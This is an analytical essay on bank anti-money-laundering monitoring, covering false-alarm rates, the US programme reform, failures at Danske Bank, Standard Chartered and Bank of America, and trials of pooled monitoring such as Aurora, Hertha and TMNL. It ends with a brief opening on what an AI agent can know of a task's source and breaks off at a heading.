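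A report on someone nobody is investigating today can also become useful later. The European police agency Europol found in 2017 that only about 10% of reports were likely to have immediate investigative value, with most of the rest stored for later use. American agencies have defended the volume of reports on similar grounds. They told the GAO that they were generally worried about an industry proposal to raise the dollar amounts above which banks must file. Doubling the amounts would have removed 65% of currency transaction reports and 21% of suspicious activity reports in 2018.

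The banks reply that false alarms take investigators away from serious cases. *Testimony of Greg Baer*, given to the Senate's banking committee in 2018 on behalf of the large banks, blames the way examiners grade banks. Baer argued that examiners do not know of or consider a bank's successes with law enforcement, so they look at what they can count, such as alerts generated and reports filed. Bank staff then spend their time on those numbers instead of following up the most important reports.

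A former investigator told Redhead that working in a first-line review team was "like drinking from a fire hose", and Redhead writes that reviewers become less sensitive to risk as the work becomes routine. His interviewees estimated that 50–60% of alerts raised by bank staff who deal with customers lead to a report. McKinsey's *The investigator-centered approach to financial crime* claims that the overwhelming majority of alerts that lead to enforcement investigations begin with an inquiry from law enforcement or another outside partner. If that is right, software alerts take up most of the reviewers' time but produce few of the results.

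FinCEN estimated that each suspicious activity report takes 1.98 hours, while a Bank Policy Institute survey found 21.41, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. Much of the gap may come from differences in what is counted. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, relays the complaint that the official estimate leaves out reviewing alerts and turning them into cases. Both sides have a stake in the estimate, since the banks want a lighter duty and the agencies receive the reports without paying for them.

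A bank could help settle the disagreement by testing how much more often reviewers recognise a true alert when they have longer to review it. If the bank narrows its rules so that the false positive rate falls to 0.5% and sensitivity to 70%, it will have about 5,070 alerts, 70 of them true, and the same 5,040 hours of staff time will allow nearly an hour per alert. With half an hour per alert, reviewers recognised 40 of 80 true alerts. If the extra time raises their success rate from 50% to 80%, they will recognise 56 of the 70, and the bank will find more crime with half the alerts. If the rate stays at 50%, they will recognise only 35. The bank will find more crime than before if the success rate exceeds about 57%.

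So the banks' argument holds only if reviewers do noticeably better with more time. That seems plausible where the reviewer has a customer's file to study. It is less obvious in New York, where another half hour with the same payment message may reveal nothing new, and the time is better spent writing a good letter to the respondent. No source here measured whether extra time helps. A bank could find out by planting known cases among its alerts and giving reviewers different amounts of time.

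A bank cannot safely reduce alerts just because it lacks the staff to read them. Redhead notes that FinCEN has penalised banks that capped alerts at a workable number and so failed to identify activity they should have reported.

### The American reform

Since 2020, US regulators have been trying to change what they require of banks' anti-money-laundering programmes, and have gone back and forth over whether to judge a programme by its results.

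In 2020 FinCEN asked for comments on a three-part definition of an effective programme. A bank would have to identify and reasonably mitigate its risks, follow the rules on records and reports, and give the government information with "a high degree of usefulness". The last part meant that programmes would, at least in principle, be judged partly by their results. Congress then passed the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which superseded many of these ideas. FinCEN proposed a different rule in July 2024, but withdrew it after commenters objected that it would add costs without making programmes more effective.

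Under FinCEN's current proposal, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), published on 10 April, a programme would count as effective if the bank established it properly and maintained it. To establish it, the bank would have to design it around its own assessment of its risks, with suitable controls, independent testing, training and a responsible officer in the United States. To maintain it, the bank would have to carry out that design "in all material respects". FinCEN writes that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, and that a programme can be effective without preventing every minor abuse.

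This definition sets no minimum for sensitivity, no maximum for the false alarm share and no test of whether anyone used the reports. FinCEN says the law directs it to focus on outcomes instead of dictating processes, but the definition is about design and execution. A bank could pass with alerts that are 99% false, or with a monitor that misses most laundering, if the design was reasonable and the staff followed it. FinCEN warns against "paper programs" that meet the requirements only on their face. An examiner would need some evidence of results to tell a paper programme from a sound one, but the definition does not require the bank to produce any.

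This choice has a defence. A bank can measure precision only as well as its reviewers can judge guilt, and it cannot measure sensitivity without knowing about the crimes it missed. If a rule rewarded a high share of alerts ending in reports, banks could easily satisfy it by filing more reports. Usefulness would be a better measure, but the agencies that use the reports would have to record what they did with them. Redhead recommended in 2021 that those agencies develop such feedback and that regulators then use it in their examinations.

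For banks, the larger practical change is in enforcement. Under the rule, once a bank has properly established its programme, only a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out would justify a major supervisory or enforcement action. The banking regulators would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before a significant supervisory action. Compliance Alliance's *Something Happening Here…What It Is Ain’t Exactly Clear* objects that phrases such as "effective" and "in all material respects" are imprecise, and notes that FinCEN repeatedly asks commenters whether these phrases need clarifying.

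The comment period closed on 9 June 2026. The Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other banking regulators in April, issued a matching proposal in July, and Morrison Foerster still described the rules as proposals on 26 October. A final rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues it, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to “Fundamentally Reform” BSA/AML Compliance*. On 17 November FinCEN proposed separate changes to customer due diligence. The FDIC (2026), the federal deposit insurer, welcomed them for giving banks more freedom to focus on the greatest threats.

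Concentrating on the greatest threats is the part of the reform most likely to affect false alarms, because it changes the base rate. Suppose that half of the 100 illicit payments in the earlier example of a million are among 10,000 that the bank can identify in advance as risky. With the same monitor, those 10,000 payments produce 40 true alerts and about 100 false ones, a precision of 29%, and take 70 hours to review. The other 990,000 also produce 40 true alerts, but with 9,900 false ones, and take nearly 5,000 hours. A bank that moved most of its staff to the first group would therefore lose few true alerts for each hour saved.

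To do this, the bank has to know which 10,000 payments are risky. A bank monitoring its own customers can check their files. The New York bank can sort payments only by respondent, country, size and counterparty, which will put the cement exporter's payments in the risky group and a payment on a false invoice for Turkish fabric in the other. If the bank then stops looking closely at ordinary-looking payments, launderers have another reason to make theirs look ordinary.

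## What monitoring has missed

Nobody knows what share of laundering payment monitoring catches, because banks cannot count what it misses. A false alarm leaves a closed case on file, but when the software flags nothing, the payment goes through and nobody opens a case. Regulators and investigators have publicly described a number of large failures in detail. These accounts show how banks miss laundering, but they can't be used to work out how often it happens.

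### Why nobody can measure the miss rate

To calculate the sensitivity of its monitoring, a bank would divide the number of illicit payments it flagged by the total number it handled. It can roughly estimate the first number from its reviewers' decisions, but it can't know the second, because that includes illicit payments nobody has recognised.

The bank could look for missed illicit payments in a random sample of unflagged ones. In the earlier invented example, 100 of a million payments are illicit. The monitor flags 80 of them and leaves 20 among about 990,000 unflagged payments. The bank would have to sample about 138,000 payments to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 20. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 69,000 hours, or a year's work for about 35 people. A reviewer would still have to recognise the illicit payment, which might look like an ordinary $40,000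 payment for upholstery fabric.

A bank could estimate how many launderers its monitoring has missed by adapting a method biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The bank would compare two lists of launderers. Suppose its software has correctly flagged 80 companies, and the police, working from informants, have named 50. If 10 companies are on both lists, the software found 10 of the police's 50, which suggests a sensitivity of 20% and a total of about 80 / 0.2 = 400 laundering companies.

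This method works only if the two lists are independent, and in banking they seldom are. If the police ask the bank about their 50 names and the bank then opens cases on 20 more of them, the overlap rises from 10 to 30. The bank's sensitivity now appears to be 60%, although its software has not improved. Some launderers may also go undetected by both the software and the informants, and the method would leave them out of the total.

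Planting artificial cases among the payments gives a cleaner measurement, but only of how well the monitor finds patterns that the bank's own testers thought of.

Global estimates don't fill the gap. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that the authorities seized well under 1% of such money. The seizure rate doesn't measure the share that banks catch, because courts may not confiscate the money in a payment that a bank flags, and the police may seize money that no bank flagged.

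The known failures are also a skewed sample. A regulator needs evidence of fault to fine a bank, so the published cases over-represent broken software and ignored warnings. If a correspondent with good rules and conscientious staff passes on a payment backed by a convincing false invoice, a regulator will probably never publish an order describing it.

### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, acquired a bank in Estonia in 2007 and turned it into a branch a year later. The branch profited from customers outside Estonia, many of them companies with ties to Russia and other former Soviet states. Bruun & Hjejle's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018), which the law firm wrote for Danske, put these customers' payments at about €200 billion between 2007 and 2015. That is about €22 billion a year, more than the Estonian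 economy produced.

According to a summary by JD Supra, the investigation covered 10,000 customers in the branch's non-resident portfolio and another 5,000 outside it. Danske Bank (2018) put the number of payments at 9.5 million. By September 2018 the investigators had examined about 6,200 customers, starting with those who looked riskiest, and found the vast majority suspicious. They did not estimate how much of the €200 billion was criminal, though the whole sum is often wrongly quoted as the amount laundered.

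The branch needed correspondents to pay dollars, and press reports named three: JPMorgan, Deutsche Bank and Bank of America. For each payment they got a message with the name of a company, often a British partnership or an offshore firm, and the Estonian branch as its bank. One such message says little. Added up, they looked strange. Deutsche Bank cleared more than $267 billion for the branch from 2007 to 2015, in 1,638,844 transactions, according to the New York order that OCCRP's *Deutsche Bank Fined for Dealings with Epstein and Money Laundering Banks* quotes. That comes to about 17,000 payments a month, averaging $163,000. At least $150 billion, or 56% of the money, came from Russia and other former Soviet states. (Bruun & Hjejle's total covers the non-resident customers in every currency, and New York's covers everything the branch sent through one correspondent, so the two do not add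 up to anything.)

*Exceptional release of cross-border payments made by banks in Estonia*, later published by the country's central bank, Eesti Pank, shows that Danske handled a large share of all cross-border payments and that its volumes grew strongly until 2014. A reviewer did not need customer files to find this odd in a country of 1.3 million people. The correspondents did not have the national figures at the time, but each had its own totals for the branch.

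JPMorgan stopped clearing dollars for the branch in 2013 over money-laundering concerns about its non-resident customers. JPMorgan had earlier dropped FBME, a bank with a Tanzanian licence that did most of its business in Cyprus. Berthelsen (2020) calls both banks JPMorgan's castoffs. Deutsche Bank kept both as clients.

New York's Department of Financial Services fined Deutsche Bank $150 million for this in July 2020. The fine also covers the bank's dealings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, so it does not measure the correspondent failings alone. According to Constantine Cannon's (2020) summary of the order, the department alleged that Deutsche Bank had notice that both foreign banks were engaged in money laundering. Deutsche Bank had given both its highest risk ratings. It had dealt with the Estonian branch since 2007, and the branch's customers had set off many alerts, according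 to the trade publication WealthBriefingAsia. Deutsche Bank did not end the relationship until 2015.

Deutsche Bank's committee for screening North American clients knew of FBME's association with Russian organised crime, but the bank still cleared $618 billion for FBME. It stopped after FinCEN named FBME a "primary money laundering concern" in July 2014. By then, according to OCCRP, no other major Western bank still had a correspondent relationship with FBME.

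Two correspondents received much the same kind of messages from the same branch, but JPMorgan left two years before the other because it gave more weight to what it saw. Different knowledge of the customers is unlikely to explain the gap, since neither bank had done due diligence on them.

Deutsche Bank may also have believed what Danske told it. In December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty in a US court to conspiring to defraud American banks, admitting that it had misled them about the Estonian branch's customers and controls to keep its access to dollars. In 2007 Danske's own supervisor, the Danish FSA, had asked it about money-laundering risks in Estonia. The chief auditor and the head of the legal department, who was also responsible for anti-money-laundering work, both replied that there were no problems. That same year, the Estonian supervisor inspected the Estonian bank and found deficiencies.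 It reported its inspection findings to the Danish authorities in 2007, 2009, 2012, 2013 and 2014.

The warning that did most to bring the affair to light came from an employee, Howard Wilkinson, who ran Danske's trading unit in the Baltic countries. In December 2013 he wrote to head office about a British partnership with an account at the branch. Its financial statements, filed in a public register in Britain, described it as dormant, but large sums were passing through its account in Tallinn. A correspondent bank that had picked this partnership out of the payments could have made the same comparison, using only the name in the payment messages and the total it had cleared.

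### Standard Chartered

In 2012 Standard Chartered, a British bank with most of its business in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, paid New York's Department of Financial Services $340 million over payments for Iranian customers. The settlement also required the bank to accept an independent monitor at its New York branch, who tested the branch's transaction monitoring system and found that it had failed to flag a large number of potentially high-risk payments. Many came from the group's subsidiary in Hong Kong and its branches in the United Arab Emirates.

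The New York branch cleared dollars for these offices much as a correspondent does for a respondent, and it saw their customers only through the payments. The fault was in the detection rules, which contained errors that the bank had not discovered because it had tested the system inadequately before and after launching it. In August 2014 the department ordered the bank to pay another $300 million, made the New York branch suspend dollar clearing for high-risk business customers in Hong Kong, and required the bank to drop some customers in the Emirates.

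The department found that the system had failed to flag payments that someone should have reviewed under the bank's own standards. It did not establish that these payments were criminal, but this is an unusually clear example of a miss because the rules failed on data the bank already had. Two years later the department adopted Part 504, which requires the kind of testing that would have exposed the errors.

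### Bank of America

On 13 October 2026 three US agencies announced penalties against Bank of America. FinCEN assessed $1.2 billion, the OCC $750 million, and the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions, $11.6 million. The total is about $1.21 billion because FinCEN credits the OCC's penalty against its own, as TRACE International's *A Treasury Enforcement Action Echoes the Administration’s Anti-Corruption Priorities* explains.

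The case is sometimes told as one story, but only part of it concerns correspondent banking:

| Finding | Agency | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| The bank failed to conduct due diligence on foreign institutions' correspondent accounts (admitted) | FinCEN | Correspondent accounts |
| It sent correspondent payments through banks under sanctions, by technical and human error | OFAC | Correspondent payments |
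| It reported more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions late (admitted) | FinCEN | The whole bank |
| It did not properly monitor trillions of dollars in transactions | OCC | The whole bank |
| It knew for years that it was failing to pass suspicious activity to its investigators | OCC | The whole bank |
| It sent wires with inaccurate names for the sender | OCC | Wire transfers |

FinCEN's findings cover January 2018 to July 2025. The bank admitted that it had violated the law "willfully". To establish this, FinCEN needs to show only reckless disregard or willful blindness, and does not have to prove that anyone at the bank knew the conduct was illegal.

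*Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion*, which restates the Treasury's announcement, reports that more than $1 billion of the $5 billion involved what the Treasury regards as priority risks, including Chinese money-laundering networks, fraud and possible trade-based laundering near the Mexican border. (Trade-based laundering hides criminal money in payments for goods, for example through false invoices.) The announcement does not divide the $5 billion between correspondent accounts and other business, so the figure cannot be used to measure what correspondent monitoring misses.

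Bank of America eventually reported these transactions, so they are not quite a measure of what it missed. A bank generally has 30 days to file a report after it detects the facts that warrant one, and Bank of America took longer. Under its agreement with FinCEN, it must work with an outside firm to search its past payments for suspicious transactions it never noticed. The search will produce a count, but only of those that a second review can recognise.

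The $5 billion is also very little compared with the bank's business. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, said the bank processes hundreds of trillions of dollars a year. Even at $100 trillion a year, the late reports would cover about one in every 150,000 dollars it processed over the seven and a half years. A bank could have missed ten times as much without any visible change in its totals.

The OCC had described part of the mechanism two years earlier, in a December 2024 order whose findings the bank neither admitted nor denied. It wrote that the monitoring system lacked appropriate thresholds for deciding when to investigate an alert. The software could therefore flag a payment without the alert ever reaching an investigator. The OCC also found that the bank had too few resources for the investigations it did open.

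More than a year after that order, the bank was still failing to pass on potentially suspicious activity, according to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026). A gap in its monitoring had also let potential trade-based laundering through, and its auditors had overlooked long-standing problems that government examiners later found. The bank told CNBC that it had invested billions in compliance and was "far along" in fixing the faults.

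Akiva reports in *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties*, for the Daily Wire, that Treasury investigators also found the bank relied heavily on police inquiries and warnings from other banks to identify suspicious activity. If the police supply the names, a large overlap between the bank's list of cases and the police's list is not evidence that the bank's monitoring works.

*OCC Fines Bank of America $750M and American Express $350M* (2026) lists inaccurate names on wires among the reasons for the OCC's penalty. These errors also matter for other banks, because a bank further along the chain matches and screens the names it receives and cannot tell when the bank before it supplied the wrong one.

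### Would knowing the customers have helped?

These cases have at least five separate causes, and a customer's file would help with some far more than others.

The Estonian branch already had suspicious business when Deutsche Bank began clearing for it in 2007, so the correspondent's baseline for normal activity probably included illicit money from the start. A customer file is a good remedy for this because it supplies a standard that does not depend on past payments. If a partnership has no staff and no premises, $15 million a month is as suspicious in the first month as in the sixtieth. A comparison with other banks might have partly served the same purpose for less money. The growth up to 2014 should also have stood out against any baseline that the correspondent did not keep updating.

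A dishonest respondent is harder to deal with because it controls which customer files the correspondent sees. If Deutsche Bank had asked for all 10,000 files, the branch would have chosen what to send, and Bruun & Hjejle considered 42 of its employees and agents to have been involved in suspicious activity. Many of the files would have been of little use anyway, since Bruun & Hjejle also found that the branch often did not know who controlled its customers. To gain much, the correspondent would have had to do the due diligence itself, which the FATF decided not to demand. As a middle course, it could have picked the few dozen companies with the largest totals and looked them up in public registers, without asking the respondent anything. Wilkinson's discovery suggests that this would have found something.

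No correspondent had a full view of the branch's customers either, because each saw only the payments it carried. A customer's own bank sees more, but not everything. Even if the New York bank had the complete Accra file on the furniture maker, including its owners, its accounts and photographs of the workshop, a false invoice for fabric would be consistent with a company that makes furniture and buys fabric. To find the fraud, someone would have to learn whether the fabric was ever shipped.

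Better information does not correct a faulty rule. Standard Chartered's New York branch already had the data it needed to flag the payments. Even if it had also held the Hong Kong customers' files, a reviewer would have had no reason to open them, because no alert pointed to those customers. Files can help a bank write better rules, but a bank that does not test simple rules is unlikely to get complicated ones right. Faulty rules are the cheapest of the five causes to fix, and a bank can fix them without anyone else's cooperation.

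Banks also failed to act on signals they did see. Deutsche Bank had the alerts and the risk ratings, and it knew of FBME's link to organised crime, which is about as much as anyone could hope to learn from a customer file. Knowing more about the customers would have given it more reasons to leave without strengthening its incentive to do so. The account earned fees every month, while the penalty came five years after the relationship with the Estonian branch had ended and also covered an unrelated scandal about a private client.

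Bank of America is the most useful case here because much of the failure concerned its own customers. The bank had a legal duty to identify them and understand their business, could question them directly, and had their account histories. Some of its reports were still years late, and some of its alerts never reached an investigator. The OCC also found its customer due diligence deficient, so the case cannot separate poor monitoring from poor knowledge of customers. But it is evidence against the idea that correspondents miss laundering mainly because they do not know whose money it is.

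How much weight the published cases deserve is debatable. When a bank ignores warnings, regulators can find the emails and unread alerts. When it misses something because it has only a partial view, it leaves almost no evidence, so these failures could be far more common than the published cases suggest. Customer files would probably have made little difference in the best-known failures, but they might help considerably with those that nobody has found.

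### What monitoring did catch

The same cases also include successes. JPMorgan concluded that the Estonian branch was too risky five years before the public knew the size of the problem. Deutsche Bank's software repeatedly flagged the branch's customers, so the technical part of the monitoring seems to have worked, but the bank failed to make the right decision in response.

When FinCEN acted against the bank FBME in 2014, it cited at least 4,500 suspicious wire transfers through US correspondent accounts between 2006 and 2013, worth at least $875 million. Reports filed by correspondents are the most likely source, although FinCEN does not disclose which reports it uses. The finding cut FBME off from the dollar system. Yet $875 million is about one dollar in 700 of the $618 billion that Deutsche Bank cleared for FBME. The rest may have been legitimate, or suspicious but unnoticed, and it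 is impossible to tell which from these two figures.

The largest collection of evidence is a leaked set of more than 2,100 suspicious activity reports that banks had filed with FinCEN. BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists began publishing stories based on the reports in September 2020. The banks had flagged about $2 trillion in payments between 1999 and 2017, much of it in correspondent accounts. The reports are not a random sample, but they show that monitoring detected very large flows, often through companies about which the reporting bank knew almost nothing. In many cases the bank filed its report and kept moving money for the same customers.

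A correspondent bank that acts on what it sees can protect itself without stopping the money. After JPMorgan stopped clearing dollars for Danske's Estonian branch, other banks continued to do so, and Danske's cross-border payments from Estonia kept growing until 2014.

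## What pooling data across banks adds

A correspondent bank sees only part of the payment flow. One way around this is to pool data by searching several banks' payments together, or at least letting the banks compare what they know. Pooling should help most against schemes in which each payment looks ordinary on its own.

### A circle through three banks

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have accounts at three different banks. In March, Alder pays Birch $500,000 for timber, Birch pays Cedar $490,000 for machinery, and Cedar pays Alder $480,000 for consulting. None of the companies delivers anything. The same person secretly owns all three and repeats the payments every month. After a year, each company has invoices and bank statements for about $6 million in sales, which the owner can use to make criminal money look like business income.

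| Bank | Money in | Money out | Payment it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's | $480,000 from Cedar | $500,000 to Birch | Birch to Cedar |
| Birch's | $500,000 from Alder | $490,000 to Cedar | Cedar to Alder |
| Cedar's | $490,000 from Birch | $480,000 to Alder | Alder to Birch |

Each bank lacks the one payment that would show that the money moved in a circle. To Alder's bank, Alder looks like a company with a customer and a supplier. If the payments are two weeks apart and the companies also do some real trade, a rule that flags money passing straight through an account will probably miss them. If three correspondent banks carried one payment each, each would see even less.

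Someone who can see all three payments can follow the money back to Alder. The companies have moved $1.47 million, but Alder is only $20,000 poorer and the other two are each $10,000 richer. Tracing the circle requires only amounts, dates and identifiers that match across the banks, not customer files. The circle gives the observer a reason to ask about three companies that no single bank would have picked out, though it doesn't prove a crime.

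### Four ways to pool

The operator of a payment system handles payments between many banks, so it can search them and send each bank a risk score for its accounts. But it sees only the payments that pass through its system, so if Cedar paid Alder in cash, the operator would find a chain of two payments instead of a circle.

Banks can also send copies of their transaction records to a shared monitoring company, often called a utility. A utility can cover more kinds of payment, but the banks have to build a very large new database of transactions that reveal details of their customers' lives.

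Exchanging alerts moves far less data than pooling. Alder's bank tells Birch's bank that it suspects Alder, and Birch's bank checks its own side of the transactions. But this requires a bank to be suspicious first, and in the example no bank is.

Under federated learning, each bank trains a shared model on its own data and sends only its model changes to a central server. The server merges the changes and returns an improved model. Cedar's bank can then benefit from a case that Alder's bank solved years ago. But the server never combines the banks' payment records, so the circle stays hidden.

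### Project Aurora

The Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub tests technology for central banks. Its *Project Aurora* (2023) compared these arrangements on synthetic data, generated by computer to resemble real payments. The data covered two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses in six countries, with accounts at 29 institutions.

The researchers inserted two kinds of laundering. In layering schemes, money spread through several layers of accounts and came back together at the end. In smurfing, launderers split cash into amounts below the reporting threshold. Every scheme lasted at most 14 days. No payment had a missing field, and all banks used the same format. Addresses in real Swift messages are far less complete and consistent.

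The project first tested rules and machine-learning models on data from each bank, each country, and all six countries combined. The best model on pooled data was a graph neural network, which learns from both the accounts and the pattern of payments between them. The researchers then repeated the tests with privacy protections. The figures are approximate, and the baseline for the last column is rules run at each bank separately.

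| Arrangement | Launderers found | Fall in false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, each bank alone | Up to 25% | Baseline |
| Machine learning, each bank alone | More than 50% | 40% |
| Pooled across six countries, no privacy protection | 80% | More than 75% |
| Pooled within each country, protected | 60% | Close to 80% |
| Pooled across six countries, protected | 75% | 80% |
| Pooled within countries, federated between them | 70% | More than 75% |
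| Federated only | Slightly below 70% | 40% |

The headline result was that pooled machine learning found three times as many launderers as unpooled rules, with 80% fewer false positives. Part of that gain came from the change of software, which a bank could make without pooling. Switching from rules to machine learning at separate banks doubled the share of launderers found, to somewhat over 50%, and pooling then raised it to about 80%. Pooling had a larger effect on false positives. For every 100 that the rules produced, machine learning produced about 60 at separate banks and about 20 with pooled data.

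Federated learning alone reduced false positives by 40%, no more than separate models did. It helped banks find more of the launderers among their own customers, but it could miss the links between them, as one would expect from the Alder example.

Aurora was also a favourable test. The researchers chose laundering techniques they considered ideal for demonstrating the project's aims, and those techniques all spread money across many accounts. They acknowledge that detecting trade-based laundering may require invoices, shipping records and price data. A payments pool lacks these, so even one covering every bank would not expose a false invoice.

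### Project Hertha

*Project Hertha* (2025), a later experiment by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, isolates the effect of pooling better because the banks working alone had the same type of model as the banks receiving help. It simulated a year of British retail payments, with 308 million transactions on 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks. The simulated data included 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, some with no network pattern.

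The payment system's operator saw only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and pseudonyms for the two parties. The banks saw everything about their own customers, including their use of cash. Each arrangement flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts, so an arrangement that found more illicit accounts also raised fewer false alarms.

| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the system's scores |
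|---|---|---|---|
| Types of scheme in the training data | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The banks found 12% more illicit accounts with the system's scores than without them, or five more of every hundred illicit accounts. The report calls this "a material, but small improvement". Pooling doubled accuracy for some schemes that involved many accounts at many banks, but it helped much less with schemes that used few accounts and a mixture of cash and transfers. This probably explains much of the gap between Hertha's results and Aurora's, because nearly all of Aurora's schemes were of the kind that pooling detects best.

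The gain also depended on how the banks used the scores. Banks that relied on them entirely did worse than banks that ignored them. Banks did best when they fed the scores into their own models and learned from past investigations when to trust them. Using the operator's data, an isolation forest, which had no past cases to learn from, found only 6% of the illicit accounts, while the model trained on known cases found 39%. A pool therefore needs banks to report how their investigations ended, but banks often don't know whether a customer they reported was guilty.

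Hertha covered a single country and no business accounts, so its five-percentage-point benefit cannot be applied to correspondent banking. The benefit there could be larger, because a correspondent starts without the customer information that Hertha's banks had, or smaller, because much cross-border laundering is disguised as trade. In July 2025, the BIS Innovation Hub announced a second phase of Aurora that aims to run a series of real-world trials.

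### Swift's shared detection

Swift is the obvious place to pool data on correspondent payments because most of the messages already cross its network. It has worked on this in two separate ways, which are easily confused in press coverage.

In October 2024 Swift (2024) announced a commercial anomaly detection service, available from January 2025, that extends a payment-screening tool for small and medium-sized banks. According to FF News' *Swift to Launch AI-Powered Fraud Defence to Enhance Cross-Border Payments* (2024), it draws on pseudonymised data from the billions of transactions on Swift's network each year, so a small bank can compare a payment with far more traffic than its own. Swift reported a successful pilot but gave no detection or error rates in the announcement.

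In May 2024, Swift began an experiment in which banks share information with one another. It started with ten institutions, including Deutsche Bank, HSBC and BNY Mellon, and had 13 by September 2025. In one test, participants used privacy technology to check intelligence about suspicious accounts with each other in real time. In another, they trained a federated model on ten million artificial transactions. Swift (2025) reported that this model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data.

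"Twice as effective" could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 90%. The result also concerns fraud, which is easier to label than laundering. Swift said it would recruit more participants and then run a second phase on real transactions.

### The Dutch dragnet dispute

In 2020 five Dutch banks, including ING, ABN AMRO and Rabobank, went further than any of these trials by setting up a shared utility, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL), to look for patterns that no single bank could spot. Together the banks handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly.

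A Dutch government bill would have let banks pool the transactions of all their customers, leaving out only private individuals' payments below €100. IAPP's *Dutch DPA says money laundering bill would cause 'unprecedented mass surveillance'* (2022) reports that the data protection authority called this "a banking dragnet" that would bring unprecedented mass surveillance. The authority objected that the intrusion was out of proportion to the aim. Almost everyone in the pool is innocent, and a year of someone's payments can reveal their illnesses, religion and political donations.

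In July 2024 the banks decided to wind down TMNL's operations because they considered its model incompatible with the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, as *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (O'Donoghue, 2024) reported. The regulation permits joint monitoring only for higher-risk customers and for customers about whom a bank needs more information to decide whether they are higher-risk. Loyens & Loeff's *The EU AML package and implications for the Dutch draft action plan* describes the same limit. According to Nextens, the finance minister told parliament that TMNL did not meet the new rules. The banks said they would explore a model that could work under the regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, according to DNB's *European AML/CFT Framework*. Because the banks closed TMNL for legal reasons, its closure is little evidence of how well pooled monitoring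 finds laundering.

The regulation is also broader than the Dutch plan in some respects. An official Dutch comparison, *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring uit het AML-pakket*, notes that businesses other than banks may join from anywhere in the EU, and may share customer information and suspicious transactions as well as ordinary payment data. The national financial intelligence unit must approve sharing a suspicious transaction. Supervisors must verify a pool's safeguards before it starts, together with the data protection authority where appropriate.

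Restricting pooling to higher-risk customers protects most people's privacy, but it also removes much of the benefit of pooling. Alder, Birch and Cedar each look low-risk to their own banks. Unless one of the banks already has doubts, none would pool its company's payments, and the circle would stay hidden. The Dutch authority is still not satisfied, and in *Implementation of anti-money laundering legislation only justified if proven effective* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026) it asks for a mandatory evaluation and sufficient safeguards in the bill that carries out the EU rules.

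### What encryption can answer

Supporters of pooling reply that banks can analyse data together without reading one another's files. Aurora tested this. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, but encrypting everything made the data too large to work with. The researchers therefore encrypted only personal details, such as account identifiers, and added random noise to the transaction data. In tests on simulated payments, this modestly lowered the share of launderers found, from about 80% to 75%.

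Encryption, added noise and federated learning only partly protect customer data. Whoever holds the key can link encrypted data back to a person, so it may still legally count as personal data. An attacker with outside information may be able to infer what the noise was meant to hide, and in federated learning the model updates can reveal the data used to train the model.

Even perfect encryption would address only part of the Dutch objection. It would stop bank staff from browsing strangers' payments, but software would still screen everyone's payments, and an alert is useless until someone can connect it to a customer.

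### Losing every bank at once

A shared warning can also do more damage than a private one. Suppose an honest company has accounts at three banks, and each bank has a 1% chance of wrongly closing its account. If the banks decide independently, the company has about a one-in-a-million chance of losing all three accounts. If they all follow whichever bank acts first, the chance rises to about 3%. A respondent bank faces the same danger with its correspondents, so the Ghanaian bank could lose its access to dollars because of one mistaken alert.

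Sharing suspicions can also make them seem better supported than they are. If Alder's bank sends a warning and Birch's bank raises its risk rating in response, Alder's bank may mistake the higher rating for independent confirmation of its own suspicion.

The usual remedy is to make each bank decide for itself. Under the EU regulation, a bank may not act against a customer on the pool's information alone. This helps if the bank investigates, but a bank that earns little from the customer and fears a penalty can easily find a second reason and close the account instead.

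### Singapore's narrower exchange

Singapore's system lets banks share information about suspicious customers without pooling everyone else's payments. The central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, launched the platform, called COSMIC, with six large banks in April 2024. It initially covered three risks: the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation. A bank may share information about a customer only if the customer's behaviour shows enough warning signs from an agreed list. It can then ask another bank that deals with the customer for information, volunteer what it knows, or, in more serious cases, place an alert on the platform.

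American banks also share information, but they want stronger legal protection for doing so. FinCEN clarified in June 2026 what they may share to stop scams, and the Bank Policy Institute asked Congress to write the protection into law (Pape, 2026, *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*).

COSMIC's thresholds address the dragnet objection better than encryption does, because most customers never enter the system. But they also mean that a bank must first notice something suspicious through its own monitoring. After that, the banks may need to share very little data. Alder's bank already knows that Cedar pays Alder and that Alder pays Birch. If it asks Birch's bank whether Birch pays Cedar, a "yes" shows that the payments form a circle.

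## What an AI agent can see of a task from an unknown source

Alder's bank could ask about Cedar because every payment message names a payer and a recipient. An AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as web search or email) often receives tasks without such names. The firm that runs the agent can usually tell which account sent a task, but it can learn about the upstream principal only from the task itself and the traffic around it.

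### One task and four logins

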